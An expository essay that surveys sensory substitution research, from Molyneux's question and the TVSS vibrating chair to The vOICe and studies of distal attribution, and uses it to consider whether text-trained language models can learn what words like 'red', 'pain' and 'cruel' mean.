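# What sensory substitution research says about meaning learned through an unusual channel

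## The question and the ideas it needs

Sensory substitution uses a device to deliver through one sense the information that another sense normally supplies. Most of these devices are for blind people and turn camera images into touch or sound. Engineers and psychologists have built them since the 1960s. Philosophers became interested because the devices bear on a much older question about how much a mind can learn about a thing without the sense it would normally use to perceive it. More recently, researchers have asked a version of that question about language models, which are AI systems that learn from written text.

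In *Seeing with the skin* (1970), White, Saunders and colleagues worked with seven people who had been blind from birth. Each had spent over 40 hours in a chair that used 400 vibrators to reproduce a television camera's image on their back. They could name the objects on a table and describe their arrangement, even when one object partly hid another. Does their success make it more likely that a computer system that learns only from text will learn what people mean by "red", "pain" or "cruel"?

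In sensory substitution, information about the visible world survives a change of channel. One argument from this is that the pattern matters more than the channel, and that text is one more channel. The strength of that argument depends on what "learning what people mean" involves, which may differ from word to word. "Red" names a quality perceived only through sight, "pain" names a feeling, and "cruel" expresses a judgement of someone who causes suffering.

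### Molyneux's question and Locke on colour

In July 1688 William Molyneux, an Irish scientist and politician, sent a problem to the philosopher John Locke. A man born blind has learned to tell a globe from a cube by touch. If he gains his sight and sees the two on a table, can he say which is which before touching them? Locke did not answer, but when Molyneux sent a simpler version in 1693, he printed it in the second edition of his *Essay* in 1694, together with Molyneux's own answer, which was no. Molyneux reasoned that the man knows how a cube feels but has not yet learned how something that feels that way must look. Locke agreed, but limited his answer to the man's first sight of the objects.

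The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem* traces the later dispute. George Berkeley's no was more radical than Locke's, because he held that the ideas of sight and touch are not alike at all. Leibniz said yes, arguing that the newly sighted man, given time to recover, could reason from what the two senses have in common. In the best-known modern test, in 2011, Richard Held and colleagues examined five people, blind from birth, after cataract surgery. All five could match shapes by touch alone and by sight alone, but they did barely better than chance when asked to pick out by sight a shape they had just felt. Three of them succeeded when the researchers tried again after a few days of ordinary life. The initial failure favours Locke's no for first sight, though critics doubt that the patients' new vision was good enough for a fair trial. The quick improvement leaves open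 whether the patients learned the link between the senses or already had it in some dormant form.

Shape was the hard case for Locke because he held that it reaches the mind through several senses. Colour reaches it through only one, and he thought it clear that a blind person has no idea of colour and cannot get one from words. In Book III of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, he argued that to define a word is to explain it by several other words, each standing for its own idea. This works for a complex idea because the words can pick out its parts. The idea of red is simple in Locke's sense, meaning that it has no parts, so it cannot be conveyed by a definition. His example is a studious blind man who asked his friends and consulted books about light and colours until he announced that he understood "scarlet", which he said was like the sound of a trumpet.

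Locke thought that a blind man can learn from words what a statue is, because his hands have given him the idea of shape, but cannot learn what a picture is. Someone who has seen all the colours but never a rainbow can learn "rainbow" from a good description, but a blind man given the same description cannot. Locke also distinguished the sensation of pain from its cause. Knowing the exact shape and motion of a sharp piece of steel does not give someone the idea of the pain it produces, just as knowing a correct theory of light does not give someone the idea of light. He thought that words can teach ideas such as adultery, which the mind puts together out of simpler ones without copying any pattern in nature. "Cruel" would be one of these, but the learner must already have the simple ideas that make it up, and one of those is surely pain.

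Locke's argument makes two assumptions. The first is that a word's meaning is an idea in the mind of the person who uses it. Anyone who locates meaning elsewhere, such as in a community's use of the word or in its connection to things, can accept everything Locke observed about the blind man and still reject his conclusion. The second is that a simple idea contains nothing that can be described in words. Locke himself qualified this slightly when he discussed the taste of pineapple. He allowed that a person who has never eaten one can approach the taste through its resemblance to known tastes, though the resulting idea will still be very different from the true taste. A speaker can also describe how red resembles and differs from other colours, for example that it is nearer to orange than to green. How much a learner can understand from such relations is an empirical question, and experiments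 have tested Locke's view of blind people's colour knowledge.

### Sensory substitution and cross-modal plasticity

Locke wrote that expecting words to produce the idea of a colour is expecting people to "see by the ears", a philosophy he thought fit for Sancho Panza. Peter Meijer's device The vOICe sends camera images to the ears. It scans each image from left to right and turns it into a short sound, called a soundscape, in which height becomes pitch, horizontal position becomes time and brightness becomes loudness. A bright line that climbs from lower left to upper right becomes a rising tone. The version in *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility* (2025) uses images of 64 by 64 pixels. Locke's objection does not quite apply to the device, because he was objecting to definitions, and a soundscape is not a definition. It changes with the scene in front of the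 camera, by a fixed rule, whether or not anyone has described the scene. *Specificity and flexibility in sensory substitution* (2026) includes action as well as perception among the purposes of such devices, so a glove that vibrates to guide the wearer's grasp also counts as one.

Sensory substitution is done by equipment, while cross-modal plasticity happens in the brain, when areas that usually serve one sense come to respond to input from another. The term covers changes that follow the loss of a sense and, as *How learning to read Braille in visual and tactile domains* (2025) describes, changes that follow training. In *The transformation of sensory to perceptual braille letter representations*, Haupt, Graumann and colleagues (2024) scanned the brains of 15 people, blind from birth or early in life, as single braille letters rose under their left or right index finger. The researchers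 trained a classifier, a program that sorts patterns, to tell letters apart from brain activity during reading with one hand, then tested it on activity from the other hand. It succeeded almost only in areas that sighted people use for reading print, including early visual cortex. In areas that process touch, the classifier could tell letters apart only when the training and test data came from the same hand. So the visual areas carried something closer to the letter's identity than to its feel on a particular finger, and the patterns there also reflected how similar the readers judged pairs of letters to be.

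Haupt and colleagues call such patterns representations, a common term in research on brains and AI. A representation is an internal state that varies with some feature of the world and that the system uses in producing its behaviour. Use has to be tested separately, because an experimenter may be able to identify a letter from cortical activity that the brain doesn't use. It was therefore worth comparing the patterns with the readers' own judgements.

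### How a text-trained model learns

A text-trained model is a language model whose only training data is text. Developers start by splitting a very large collection of documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a number from a fixed vocabulary. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so the number for "red" is no more related to redness than the sound of the word is.

The model itself is a neural network, layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is called a weight, and at the outset the weights are close to random. Given a string of tokens, say "she touched the stove and burned her", the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. Training compares that output with the token that actually came next. As *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026)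 and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) both set out, the measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single prediction is

−log p(actual next token | preceding tokens).

If the next word was "hand" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.8, the loss would be about 0.2. An algorithm then works out how each weight contributed to the error and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, this first stage, known as pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing.

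When a string occurs often in the training text, the best prediction for each possible next token is the share of those occurrences in which it followed. If "burned her" occurs a hundred times and "hand" follows in thirty of them, the loss is lowest when the model gives "hand" a probability of 0.3. Most long strings, however, occur once or never, and a table of counts can't help with a sentence nobody has written before. To predict well in these cases, the weights have to capture regularities that carry over from one sentence to another. Training involves no actual stoves and rewards only good prediction of tokens. It doesn't specify what those regularities are, or whether they concern only words or also the stoves and hands that people write about.

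Few leading models of 2026 learn only this way. Developers now include pictures and audio in pre-training. Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that most systems that handle them convert images, sound and robot actions into tokens before the language network processes them. A second stage, post-training, adds feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model receives a reward for answers that people prefer. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can supply the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing when the model is used.

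The text-only model is therefore a simplified test case, useful in the same way that people blind from birth are useful in studies of colour knowledge. If it gets something right about colour, the information must have come from text, whereas it is harder to tell where a model trained on a billion photographs got the same information. However, a failure in a text-only model is weak evidence about a system that has also had images and feedback.

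### The symbol grounding problem

The classic reason to doubt that text could be enough comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, by the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990). Harnad describes trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more characters, never to what any of them mean. With a first language and some experience of the world, you might work out the meanings, as scholars do with dead languages. Harnad thought this would be impossible if Chinese had to be your first language, and added in a note that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they are about. The symbol grounding problem is how a system could have grounding without borrowing it from the people who read its output. Harnad proposed grounding a basic stock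 of words in the senses, so that words defined in terms of them would be grounded too. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes".

That proposal resembles Locke's rule that words can teach a complex idea once experience has supplied the simple ones. It does not transfer neatly to a language model. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI, programs that shuffle symbols by explicit rules. John Searle's earlier Chinese Room argument, about a man who follows rules for answering in Chinese without understanding a word, was directed at neural networks as well. Harnad's solution gave neural networks the job of learning which features of sensory input mark out a horse. A text-trained model is a neural network, so it falls outside his criticism, but it doesn't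 do that job either because it takes in only text. The note about Chinese literature does describe its training data rather well. Harnad returned to the subject in *Language Writ Large* (2024), a conversation with GPT-4 in which he distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and action, from the indirect grounding that words can pass on.

### Three senses of "represents the same thing"

The question of whether a model or a blind person represents the same thing as a sighted speaker combines at least three questions, and the word "burn" illustrates how they differ.

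*Relational structure* is the pattern of similarities and differences among a set of things. For most English speakers, a burn is a lot like a scald, less like a bruise, and not much like a haircut. They also associate burns with stoves, blisters and cold water. Two systems share a relational structure if their patterns match, even if their items are made of different things.

*Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it is about. "Burn", for example, refers to a certain kind of injury. A small child who knows only that stoves cause burns and a surgeon who grades them by depth have very different webs of association, but they are talking about the same injuries. So two people can share reference even when the structure of their associations differs. Whether shared structure is enough for shared reference is a separate and contested question.

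A representation's *role in feeling and action* is its effect on what whoever has it feels and does. Someone who has been burned pulls their hand away from a hot pan, winces at someone else's accident and moves the kettle out of a toddler's reach. Much of this depends on affect, which is felt emotion, pleasure or distress. Psychologists call its positive or negative direction valence. Feeling and action usually occur together in people, but they need not in a machine. A robot with a heat sensor could pull back from the stove without feeling pain.

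The long argument over whether text can teach meaning looks less like a single dispute once these senses of "meaning" are separated. In the survey by Xie and Alanwar, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another, which is a claim about structure. Anders Søgaard holds that a model can probably learn reference from raw text. Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy accept that models trained on text approximate human judgements of how similar words are, but object that they lack the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that words carry for people. Piantadosi and Hill could be right about the structure of "burn" even if Lake and Murphy are right that the models lack some of what the word carries for people.

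## From camera image to perceived object

The argument that the pattern matters more than the channel depends on which pattern a device sends. If the device's conversion rule leaves something out, the user can recover it only by guessing or from other knowledge.

### The TVSS

The chair that White and colleagues used was part of the tactile vision substitution system (TVSS), which Paul Bach-y-Rita's group in San Francisco built in the 1960s. The user sat in a dental chair, aimed a television camera on a tripod by turning two wheels, and zoomed with a lever. A circuit divided the picture into a 20-by-20 grid, and each of the 400 cells controlled one vibrator in the back of the chair. The vibrators had tips 1 mm wide, stood 12 mm apart and covered a square of skin about 25 cm across. Each buzzed at 60 cycles per second when its part of the picture was bright and stayed still when that part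 was dark.

The skin therefore received 400 yes-or-no values at any moment. Neighbouring parts of the picture stayed next to each other on the back. If the user panned the camera to the right, the pattern slid to the left, and if an object came closer, its pattern grew. The pattern left out colour, shades of grey and anything smaller than a cell, so a white cup in front of a white plate would have felt like a single patch. A single camera also gave no direct signal of distance.

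The vibrators were arranged on the skin in four blocks, separated by gaps at least twice the normal spacing. A stripe crossing the field had to jump these gaps, but participants felt it move smoothly and none noticed the gaps. This suggests that the order in which the vibrators came on mattered more to them than exact distances on the skin.

### The vOICe

Peter Meijer described the original version of The vOICe in *An Experimental System for Auditory Image Representations* (1992). Under *Image Mapping Options*, he explained why he preferred hearing to touch. He suspected that the nervous system can distinguish a few points on the skin but loses a lot of information when a large grid is active. By contrast, people clearly can learn to follow complicated sounds, such as speech in a noisy room. He also decided against simplifying the picture before converting it, since a filter might remove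 something the user needed.

The prototype, which he set out under *Design and Implementation*, already had the 64 by 64 pixels and left-to-right scan of the recent version, with 16 levels of brightness. Each pixel in a column set the loudness of one pure tone, and the device played the sum of that column's tones before moving on to the next column. If p<sub>ij</sub> is the brightness of the pixel in row i (counting from the bottom) and column j (counting from the left), the sound during that column's turn is

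s(t) = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>ij</sub> sin(2π f<sub>i</sub> t), for (j − 1)T/N ≤ t < jT/N,

leaving aside the starting phase of each tone. N is the number of columns and T is the time for the whole picture, which the user could set to 1.05 or 2.10 seconds. A click marked the start of each new picture.

The frequencies f<sub>i</sub> ran from 500 Hz for the bottom row to 5,000 Hz for the top. Meijer tried two ways of spacing them, and his web page *Image to Sound Mapping* gives both formulas. With M rows, they are

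linear: f<sub>i</sub> = 500 + 4,500 (i − 1)/(M − 1) Hz

exponential: f<sub>i</sub> = 500 × 10<sup>(i − 1)/(M − 1)</sup> Hz.

Linear spacing puts the tones for the 64 rows about 71 Hz apart, and it produced an annoying extra hum at that frequency. The hum disappeared with exponential spacing, which makes each tone about 3.7% higher than the one below and is closer to how people hear pitch.

A 4-by-4-pixel picture of a bright letter L, with a grey spot at the top right, illustrates how the code works. Brightness ranges from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. The frequencies are spaced exponentially.

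| Row and its tone | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4: 5,000 Hz | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Row 3: 2,321 Hz | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2: 1,077 Hz | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 1: 500 Hz | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At a scan time of 1.05 seconds, each column lasts about 0.26 seconds. The listener hears a click, then all four tones together for 0.26 seconds (the upright of the L), then the 500 Hz tone alone for about half a second (its foot), and finally the 5,000 Hz tone at half amplitude (the spot).

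If the user pans the camera left by one column, the L moves one column to the right, so the chord starts 0.26 seconds later, and the spot drops out of view. If the user instead tips the camera down by one row, everything moves up a row and the frequency of each remaining tone rises by the same factor, about 2.15. In musical terms, the pattern is transposed. With exponential spacing, a shape therefore keeps its musical intervals wherever it is in the picture, and as Meijer put it in the second part of *Image to Sound Mapping*, a straight line "sounds straight".

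Rotating a line changes the kind of sound it makes. The upright of the L is a chord lasting 0.26 seconds, while a horizontal line of the same length is a single tone lasting 1.05 seconds. The code preserves the fact that the lines are equally long, but it expresses the upright's length as a range of pitch and the horizontal line's as a duration, so the listener has to learn that they match.

The vOICe loses colour too. It also doesn't present the whole picture at once, since the user hears the left edge a second before the right. The prototype captured each image in 20 milliseconds and then took at least a second to play it, so the user heard movement as a difference between successive snapshots, whereas the TVSS pattern shifted while the camera was turning. The vOICe can't convey depth directly either, because it has one camera, but Meijer pointed out that a moving user could get depth from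 changes in perspective, as a person with one eye covered does.

Meijer wanted the mapping to be invertible, so that the picture could be reconstructed from the sound alone. He checked this with a computer before testing any listeners. As the *Results* section of the 1992 paper describes, he recorded the device's output, measured the strength of each frequency in each short slice of time, and plotted it as brightness. A face and a parked car reappeared in the plots, but when each image was converted in 1.05 seconds, neighbouring rows were barely separable.

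The blurring occurs because a very short tone does not have a sharp pitch. Under *Basic Design Considerations*, Meijer estimated that two tones lasting T/N seconds need to be about 2N/T Hz apart to be distinguishable. With 64 columns, that is 122 Hz for the fast scan and 61 Hz for the slow one. The linear spacing of 71 Hz is therefore too narrow for the fast scan and just wide enough for the slow one, and the reconstructed images confirmed this. The human ear is a further limit, since measurements suggest that a listener can separate only some 20 to 30 tones in a complex sound, far fewer than 64. A computer's success in rebuilding the face therefore shows that the sound contains the information, but a person may still be unable to extract it.

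### What people learned to recognise

White and colleagues tested the TVSS with 25 people blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later in childhood, and more than 50 sighted people, who wore blindfolds when they used the chair. Not everyone did every task. Newcomers could easily centre the image of a white disc on their back by aiming the camera, and could describe a stripe's side-to-side movement.

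Recognising shapes was harder. Participants had to say whether a figure was a circle, a square or a triangle, so guessing would be right a third of the time. With a fixed camera and no feedback on their answers, they were still near chance after 60 trials. With feedback, they reached 60% accuracy after 54 trials and took six seconds on average to answer. When they could also pan the camera, they identified every figure correctly in the third block of 18 trials, taking a second or less each time.

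The experiment can't show whether camera movement alone would have produced this improvement, because no group moved the camera without being corrected. Correction clearly helped by itself. Adding movement appears to have helped a great deal more, though White and colleagues don't report how many people took part in this task or whether the same people went through the conditions in turn. If the same people did, some of the gain came from practice. The way participants used the camera gives a clue to how movement helps. They swept it so that the figure came into view and passed out again, and the researchers thought they were attending to how the leading edge changed. A square's upright edge would appear all at once, while a circle would start as a small spot and widen.

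Judging slant was harder. The researchers photographed a checkerboard tilted 70 degrees away from the camera and asked whether its top, bottom, left or right edge was farthest away. Six blind people, all with at least 15 hours of experience, answered from the vibrations. Six sighted people looked at a screen showing which of the 400 vibrators were on, so both groups had the same information.

| | Correct | Average time |
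|---|---|---|
| Blind participants, by touch | 83% of 240 | 8.4 s |
| Sighted participants, by eye | 97% of 240 | 2.8 s |

White and colleagues argued that the coarse display probably limited performance more than the skin did, because even the sighted viewers made mistakes. Their figures don't support this very well, since the sighted viewers got only 3% of their answers wrong, while the blind participants got 17% wrong with the same 400 points. The blind participants probably spent much of their extra time turning the wheels, as the researchers suggested, but that doesn't explain their errors. The researchers also noted that blind participants easily told whether the board tilted vertically or sideways but had trouble deciding which edge was the near one. Deciding that requires knowing that equal squares look smaller when they are farther away. Five of the six had been blind from birth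 and the sixth had lost their sight before the age of four, so the difficulty may have come from unfamiliarity with perspective rather than a weakness of the skin.

The most experienced users also practised with about 25 everyday things, including a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. A new object could take up to 15 minutes to identify, but by its fifth appearance they often identified it within 10 seconds. New objects also took less time as the collection grew, which indicates that the users were learning how to explore as well as memorising particular patterns. Some of them had trouble for many hours afterwards with details inside an outline, such as the features of a face in a photograph. Users varied widely, though, and one described the shape of a hole in an object during a first session.

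Users judged how objects on a table were arranged in depth by relying on cues that artists also know. The camera looked down at the table from a low angle, so an object farther back produced a pattern higher on the skin. Size was another cue. One experienced user, a psychologist blind from birth, had taught students for several years that an object's image grows as the object approaches. He had learned this rule through words, but when he felt it happen one day in the chair, he had what the researchers called a genuine "aha" experience. This is only one anecdote, and it doesn't show whether he could have used the rule in the chair before that day.

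### Distal attribution

A person can feel a square on their back without perceiving a square object across the room. Researchers use the term distal attribution for experiencing the signal as an object in the world. For example, a blind person using a cane feels the kerb at its tip, although the pressure is in the hand. *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* quotes an early report by Bach-y-Rita's group that described TVSS users for whom information seemed "to come from in front of the camera" and not from the vibrators.

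White and colleagues reported that people described sensations on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Some also ducked when the image suddenly grew. The researchers proposed that a signal seems to come from a stable outside world if, and only if, it shifts in exact step as the person moves the sensor.

Some uses of the device require little or no camera movement. The same six blind users judged whether a pattern of bars was vertical or horizontal while hardly moving the camera. Together, they and the six sighted viewers made one mistake in 480 judgements. The claim that movement is needed is therefore stronger for locating a pattern's source than for recognising the pattern. Even for locating the source, White and colleagues reported what people said but not how many said it.

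The philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë and the psychologist Kevin O'Regan built a theory of perception around such findings. Its central idea is the sensorimotor contingency, a regular way in which sensations change when the perceiver moves. Walking towards a tree makes its image on the retina expand, and squeezing a sponge gives a different series of sensations from squeezing dry clay. On this view, perceiving means having practical mastery of these regularities. TVSS users have to replace the regularities of touch with a new set, which they can learn only by acting. The new regularities resemble those of vision, since patterns grow as the user approaches an object and slide sideways when the camera turns, so perception through the device comes to resemble vision.

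Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, accepts that moving the camera helps but gives a different reason. He treats distal attribution as an inference that the brain makes, without the person being aware of it, about the likeliest cause of a signal. The rule for such an inference is Bayes' theorem:

P(cause | signal) ∝ P(signal | cause) × P(cause).

Each possible cause's score is its prior probability multiplied by how well it would explain the signal. Something touching the back starts out as by far the most probable cause of vibrations there. If the camera stays still or someone else moves it, the user gets no evidence against this explanation. But if the user turns a wheel on the camera's tripod to the right and the pattern moves left every time, contact with an ordinary object becomes a poor explanation, because turning the wheel wouldn't usually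 move an object across the user's back. As an invented example, suppose contact starts out a thousand times likelier than a distant scene, and each turn of the wheel produces a result that is ten times likelier if the cause is a distant scene. After three turns the two explanations are equally likely, and after five the distant scene is a hundred times likelier.

In Briscoe's account, users also know where the camera is pointing because they control it. The pattern on the back carries cues about how objects are arranged in front of the camera. To locate those objects relative to their own body, users need to know the camera's position and direction. They get this from proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and from the brain's record of the commands it has sent to the muscles. Briscoe notes that a passive user could in principle get the same information another way.

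The accounts disagree about why movement matters. Hurley, Noë and O'Regan think that users must learn what their movements do to the signal. Briscoe thinks they need only enough information to work out where the signal comes from, and that moving is a very good way to get it. The disagreement matters for text-trained models. If perceiving an outside world takes practice at acting on it, these models have had none. If action matters only for the information it supplies, some of that information might reach them through text, since people often write down where they were standing and what they saw from there.

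### Testing the role of movement

Briscoe's best support from outside sensory substitution comes from experiments with prisms that shift everything a person sees to one side. In experiments that began in the late 1950s, Richard Held and Alan Hein found that people adapted to the shift if they moved their own hand while watching it, but not if an experimenter moved it for them. Later studies found adaptation in people whose limbs were moved for them, and even in people who kept still, provided the conflict between where the hand appeared to be and where it felt to be was obvious enough. Active movement made the conflict more obvious but wasn't essential. But adapting to a prism means adjusting a sense that already locates objects in space, which may be easier than learning to locate them through the skin of the back.

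A more direct test used about the simplest device possible. Siegle and Warren (2007), in *Distance perception in visual-to-tactile sensory substitution*, fixed a light sensor to one finger and a small motor to the back. The motor buzzed when the finger pointed at a light. The 31 sighted participants, wearing blindfolds, had two minutes to explore with one arm and work out how far away the light was along a track of 1.93 metres. The experimenters then removed the light, and the participants, now able to see, steered a marker to where they thought it had been. They did this 60 times and never learned how close they had come. (Briscoe discusses the 2010 journal paper on this device.)

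A single buzz contains no information about distance, so any distance has to come from combining buzzes with arm positions. If the finger points at the light from two places a distance b apart, making angles α and β with the line between them, the light is at a distance

d = b / (cot α + cot β)

from that line. With the two places 30 cm apart and both angles at 80 degrees, the light is 85 cm away. At 85 degrees it is 171 cm away. A difference of five degrees at each end doubles the distance, so small errors about the arm matter a lot.

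Siegle and Warren told 11 participants to attend to things like the angle of their arm, and told the other 20 to ignore such things and attend to the light. Those who attended to the light became more accurate and more consistent over the 60 trials, and some eventually did about as well as people judging by sight. Those who attended to their arms did not improve in the same way. People who said that the light felt more solid also made smaller errors. This could mean either that experiencing an object helped them or that success made the object feel real. Nobody received feedback, so the experiment partly fills the gap in the TVSS shape task by showing that people who can move the sensor can learn at least one spatial skill without correction.

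The researchers then changed the relation between movement and signal. Eleven participants moved the sensor to the other hand, and nine had their bodies turned 90 degrees. Accuracy did not change significantly in either group. Siegle and Warren concluded that people had learned to pick out what stayed constant, the position of the light, as their arm and the buzzing varied, rather than learning a set of contingencies tied to one arm. Briscoe regards his own account as a version of this idea.

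The result counts against a narrow reading of the sensorimotor theory, on which the learner masters particular links between muscle movements and sensations. It is weaker evidence against a broader reading, on which people learn how the signal depends on where the sensor points, whichever arm moves it. With groups of 11 and nine, the experiment could also have missed a moderate drop in accuracy. And because every participant moved the sensor, it couldn't test whether doing so is necessary. That would require moving a passive user's sensor while giving the user reliable information about its position.

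Knowing that there is an object to find may also help people perceive it. In a 1986 experiment, William Epstein and colleagues put a device on blindfolded people without explaining it. The participants noticed that the vibrations depended on their movements but never inferred that a distant object was involved. Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues thought this test was too all-or-nothing. In *There is something out there* (2005), they gave 60 students headphones with a hidden camera that converted light into sound, had most of them explore a glowing object in a dark room by moving, and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, seven explanations of what they heard. Twelve students heard recordings of other people's sessions, so their own movements did not affect the sound.

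The students with a working device soon realised that they were affecting the sound, while those hearing recordings rated random sounds as the best explanation. But the students with a working device did not immediately infer that an object was involved. They gave the true explanation, that a camera was turning a glowing object into sound, an average rating of 5.2, and gave 6.4 to the idea that sensors were converting the position of their head and hand directly into sound. The researchers then had them move a sheet of cardboard up and down in front of their face to block the light. The true explanation rose to 7.3 and became the favourite, while the sensor explanation fell to 5.4.

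This is a problem for the claim by White and colleagues that correlation with one's own movement is sufficient. An instrument that plays notes as you move your head would meet that condition with no object there. Blocking the signal gave the students evidence of something at a distance that could be hidden, as Briscoe's account would predict. However, the ratings record only which explanation people found plausible, and a student could have reasoned correctly about a hidden camera while hearing nothing but noises in the headphones.

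Practice time may also matter. Users of the *Unfolding Space Glove*, a later device that gives blind people spatial information through vibrations on the hand, linked the signals closely to their movements and to places around them. But after about two hours' use, their comments gave no clear sign of distal attribution. The early TVSS participants who reported it had trained for 20 to 40 hours, so the glove's result may be due more to short practice than to the glove itself.

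Other experiments have studied how people explore shapes. In *Sensorimotor strategies for recognizing geometrical shapes*, Bermejo, Di Paolo and colleagues (2015) compared three devices, one of which only buzzed when the wearer's head pointed at an invisible shape. As with the light sensor on the finger, the signal alone didn't convey the shape, so people had to relate the buzzes to their movements. They still quickly learned to tell shapes apart. Their sweeping movements differed between devices, but with all three they explored around the shape's border. Bermejo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Olivier Gapenne's group, in which people explored shapes with a stylus and received a vibration, a beep or a flash whenever it touched the figure. The kind of signal didn't significantly affect their success or their strategies. For simple shapes, then, the channel mattered little as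 long as the link between action and signal stayed the same.

Lines of equal length sound different at different angles in The vOICe's code, but movement seems to help people learn to judge length even so. In *Length and orientation constancy learning in 2-dimensions with auditory sensory substitution*, Stiles, Zheng and Shimojo (2015) trained 12 sighted and four blind people to judge the length of a bar whatever its angle. The bars came in five lengths, from 9 to 21 cm, and participants practised for about an hour a day over at least eight days, with feedback after each answer. Both groups improved and ended above chance. Tilting the head rotates the bar in the camera's image, so the person hears the same length as a series of different sounds. Among 11 of the sighted participants, those who tilted their heads more often improved faster (r = 0.66).

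This correlation doesn't prove that tilting caused the learning. Two of the 11 were told never to tilt, and keener learners may have explored more. Participants who had learned by tilting kept their gains when they later had to hold their heads still. The experienced TVSS users who judged bars without moving the camera fit the same pattern. Movement may matter most while someone is learning what the signals mean, and less once they know.

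## Whether using a device is perceiving or decoding

Practice makes people better at using a device, but researchers disagree about what users learn. A trained user of The vOICe may come to perceive a cup through sound, much as other people perceive one by sight. Or the user may become quick at translating sounds into shapes they already know.

Bach-y-Rita held that using a device is a form of perceiving. In *Seeing with the Brain*, Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek (2003) wrote, "We see with the brain, not the eyes." They argued that the eye sends the brain only coded pulses, and that the brain can learn to interpret pulses from the skin in the same visual terms. In *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, Deroy and Auvray (2012) thought that this view had shaped both the experiments and how people interpreted them. They proposed that using a device is more like reading.

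### The two routes

Deroy and Auvray think that learning to use a device, like learning to read, adds a new route alongside an existing one. A child learning to read can usually understand speech already, so hearing "dog" leads to the word and to everything the child knows about dogs. Reading adds a way to reach the same word by sight. The letters don't resemble the sound, so the child has to learn a code, and with practice decoding becomes so automatic that the reader stops noticing the letters. For a blind user of The vOICe, the existing route could be touch.

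| | Existing route | Added route |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | spoken word → meaning | letters → spoken word → meaning |
| The vOICe | cup in the hand → its shape → "cup" | soundscape → shape → "cup" |

A user of The vOICe can piece together a bottle from its lines or recognise the whole sound that represents it, much as a reader can spell out a word or recognise it at a glance. Either way, the user relies on knowing what a bottle is. Even identifying a right angle through the device depends on knowing what a right angle is.

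Deroy and Auvray expect the comparison to fit The vOICe better than the TVSS. The TVSS presents a square as a square pattern on the back, and people can already match shapes across touch and sight. With The vOICe, users must learn the code before they can recognize a square in a sound. Deroy and Auvray's account is therefore weakest for the TVSS, the device with the best-known reports of distal attribution.

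### What the account predicts about training

If using a device is like reading, people should learn best by combining practice with explicit teaching of the code, and they should need more teaching for sound devices than for touch devices. Memorising which sound goes with which object should work poorly, because each new object would take as much effort to learn as the last.

Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility in image to sound mapping*, trained 60 sighted adults for about half an hour on simple black-and-white figures. One group learned The vOICe's usual code. Another learned a reversed code, in which pitch stood for horizontal position and time for vertical position. A control group learned an arbitrary tone for each figure. The researchers then tested everyone on old and new figures, with five possible answers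 to each question. Only the two groups with a systematic code identified new figures more often than chance.

The control group could not have succeeded, because nothing they had learned applied to a new tone. The other groups' success shows that they learned a rule and not just a list, but a theory of perceptual learning would predict that too. Their response times are more suggestive. They took 2.5 to 3 seconds longer on new figures than on old ones, compared with 0.8 seconds longer in the control group. This is consistent with Deroy and Auvray's earlier suggestion that users might work through unfamiliar objects feature by feature, as beginning readers spell out unfamiliar words.

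Two other results fit the account less well. First, participants worked out a simple code without being taught it, as the researchers told them only that the sounds varied in duration and pitch. Deroy and Auvray allow for this, since some children work out how to read before anyone teaches them. Second, participants learned the reversed code about as well as the usual one, even though it breaks the association between high pitch and high position. Deroy and Auvray expected codes to be easier to learn when they follow associations people already have, such as this one, but they were reluctant to make predictions for devices that combine several. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the usual code.

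How the teaching is organised also matters. Moon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Early acquisition efficiency in visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, taught 63 blindfolded sighted adults to recognise 23 shapes from one-second sounds. One group learned the shapes in stages, with frequent review, and the other practised the full set from the start. The staged group spent 53 minutes on the lessons and the other group 63, with similar accuracy during learning. The staged lessons resemble a well-planned reading course, but they also gave more practice per minute, which would help with almost any skill.

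Deroy and Auvray's more distinctive prediction is that users will miss a small reversed feature in the soundscape of a familiar object, just as readers often fail to notice that "jugde" is misspelled because they recognise the whole word.

The account also implies that a device will be of little use to someone who has no existing way of knowing about what it conveys. People blind from birth know shapes by touch, but they may have little access to the conventions of pictures. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal lines lie across a pair of converging lines, and the upper one looks longer because the converging lines suggest depth. *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* discusses an experiment by Renier and colleagues with a device that turned this figure into sound. Blindfolded sighted people experienced the illusion, but nine people who had been blind from birth or infancy did not.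 Some of the blind participants said the figure reminded them of a trestle holding up a table.

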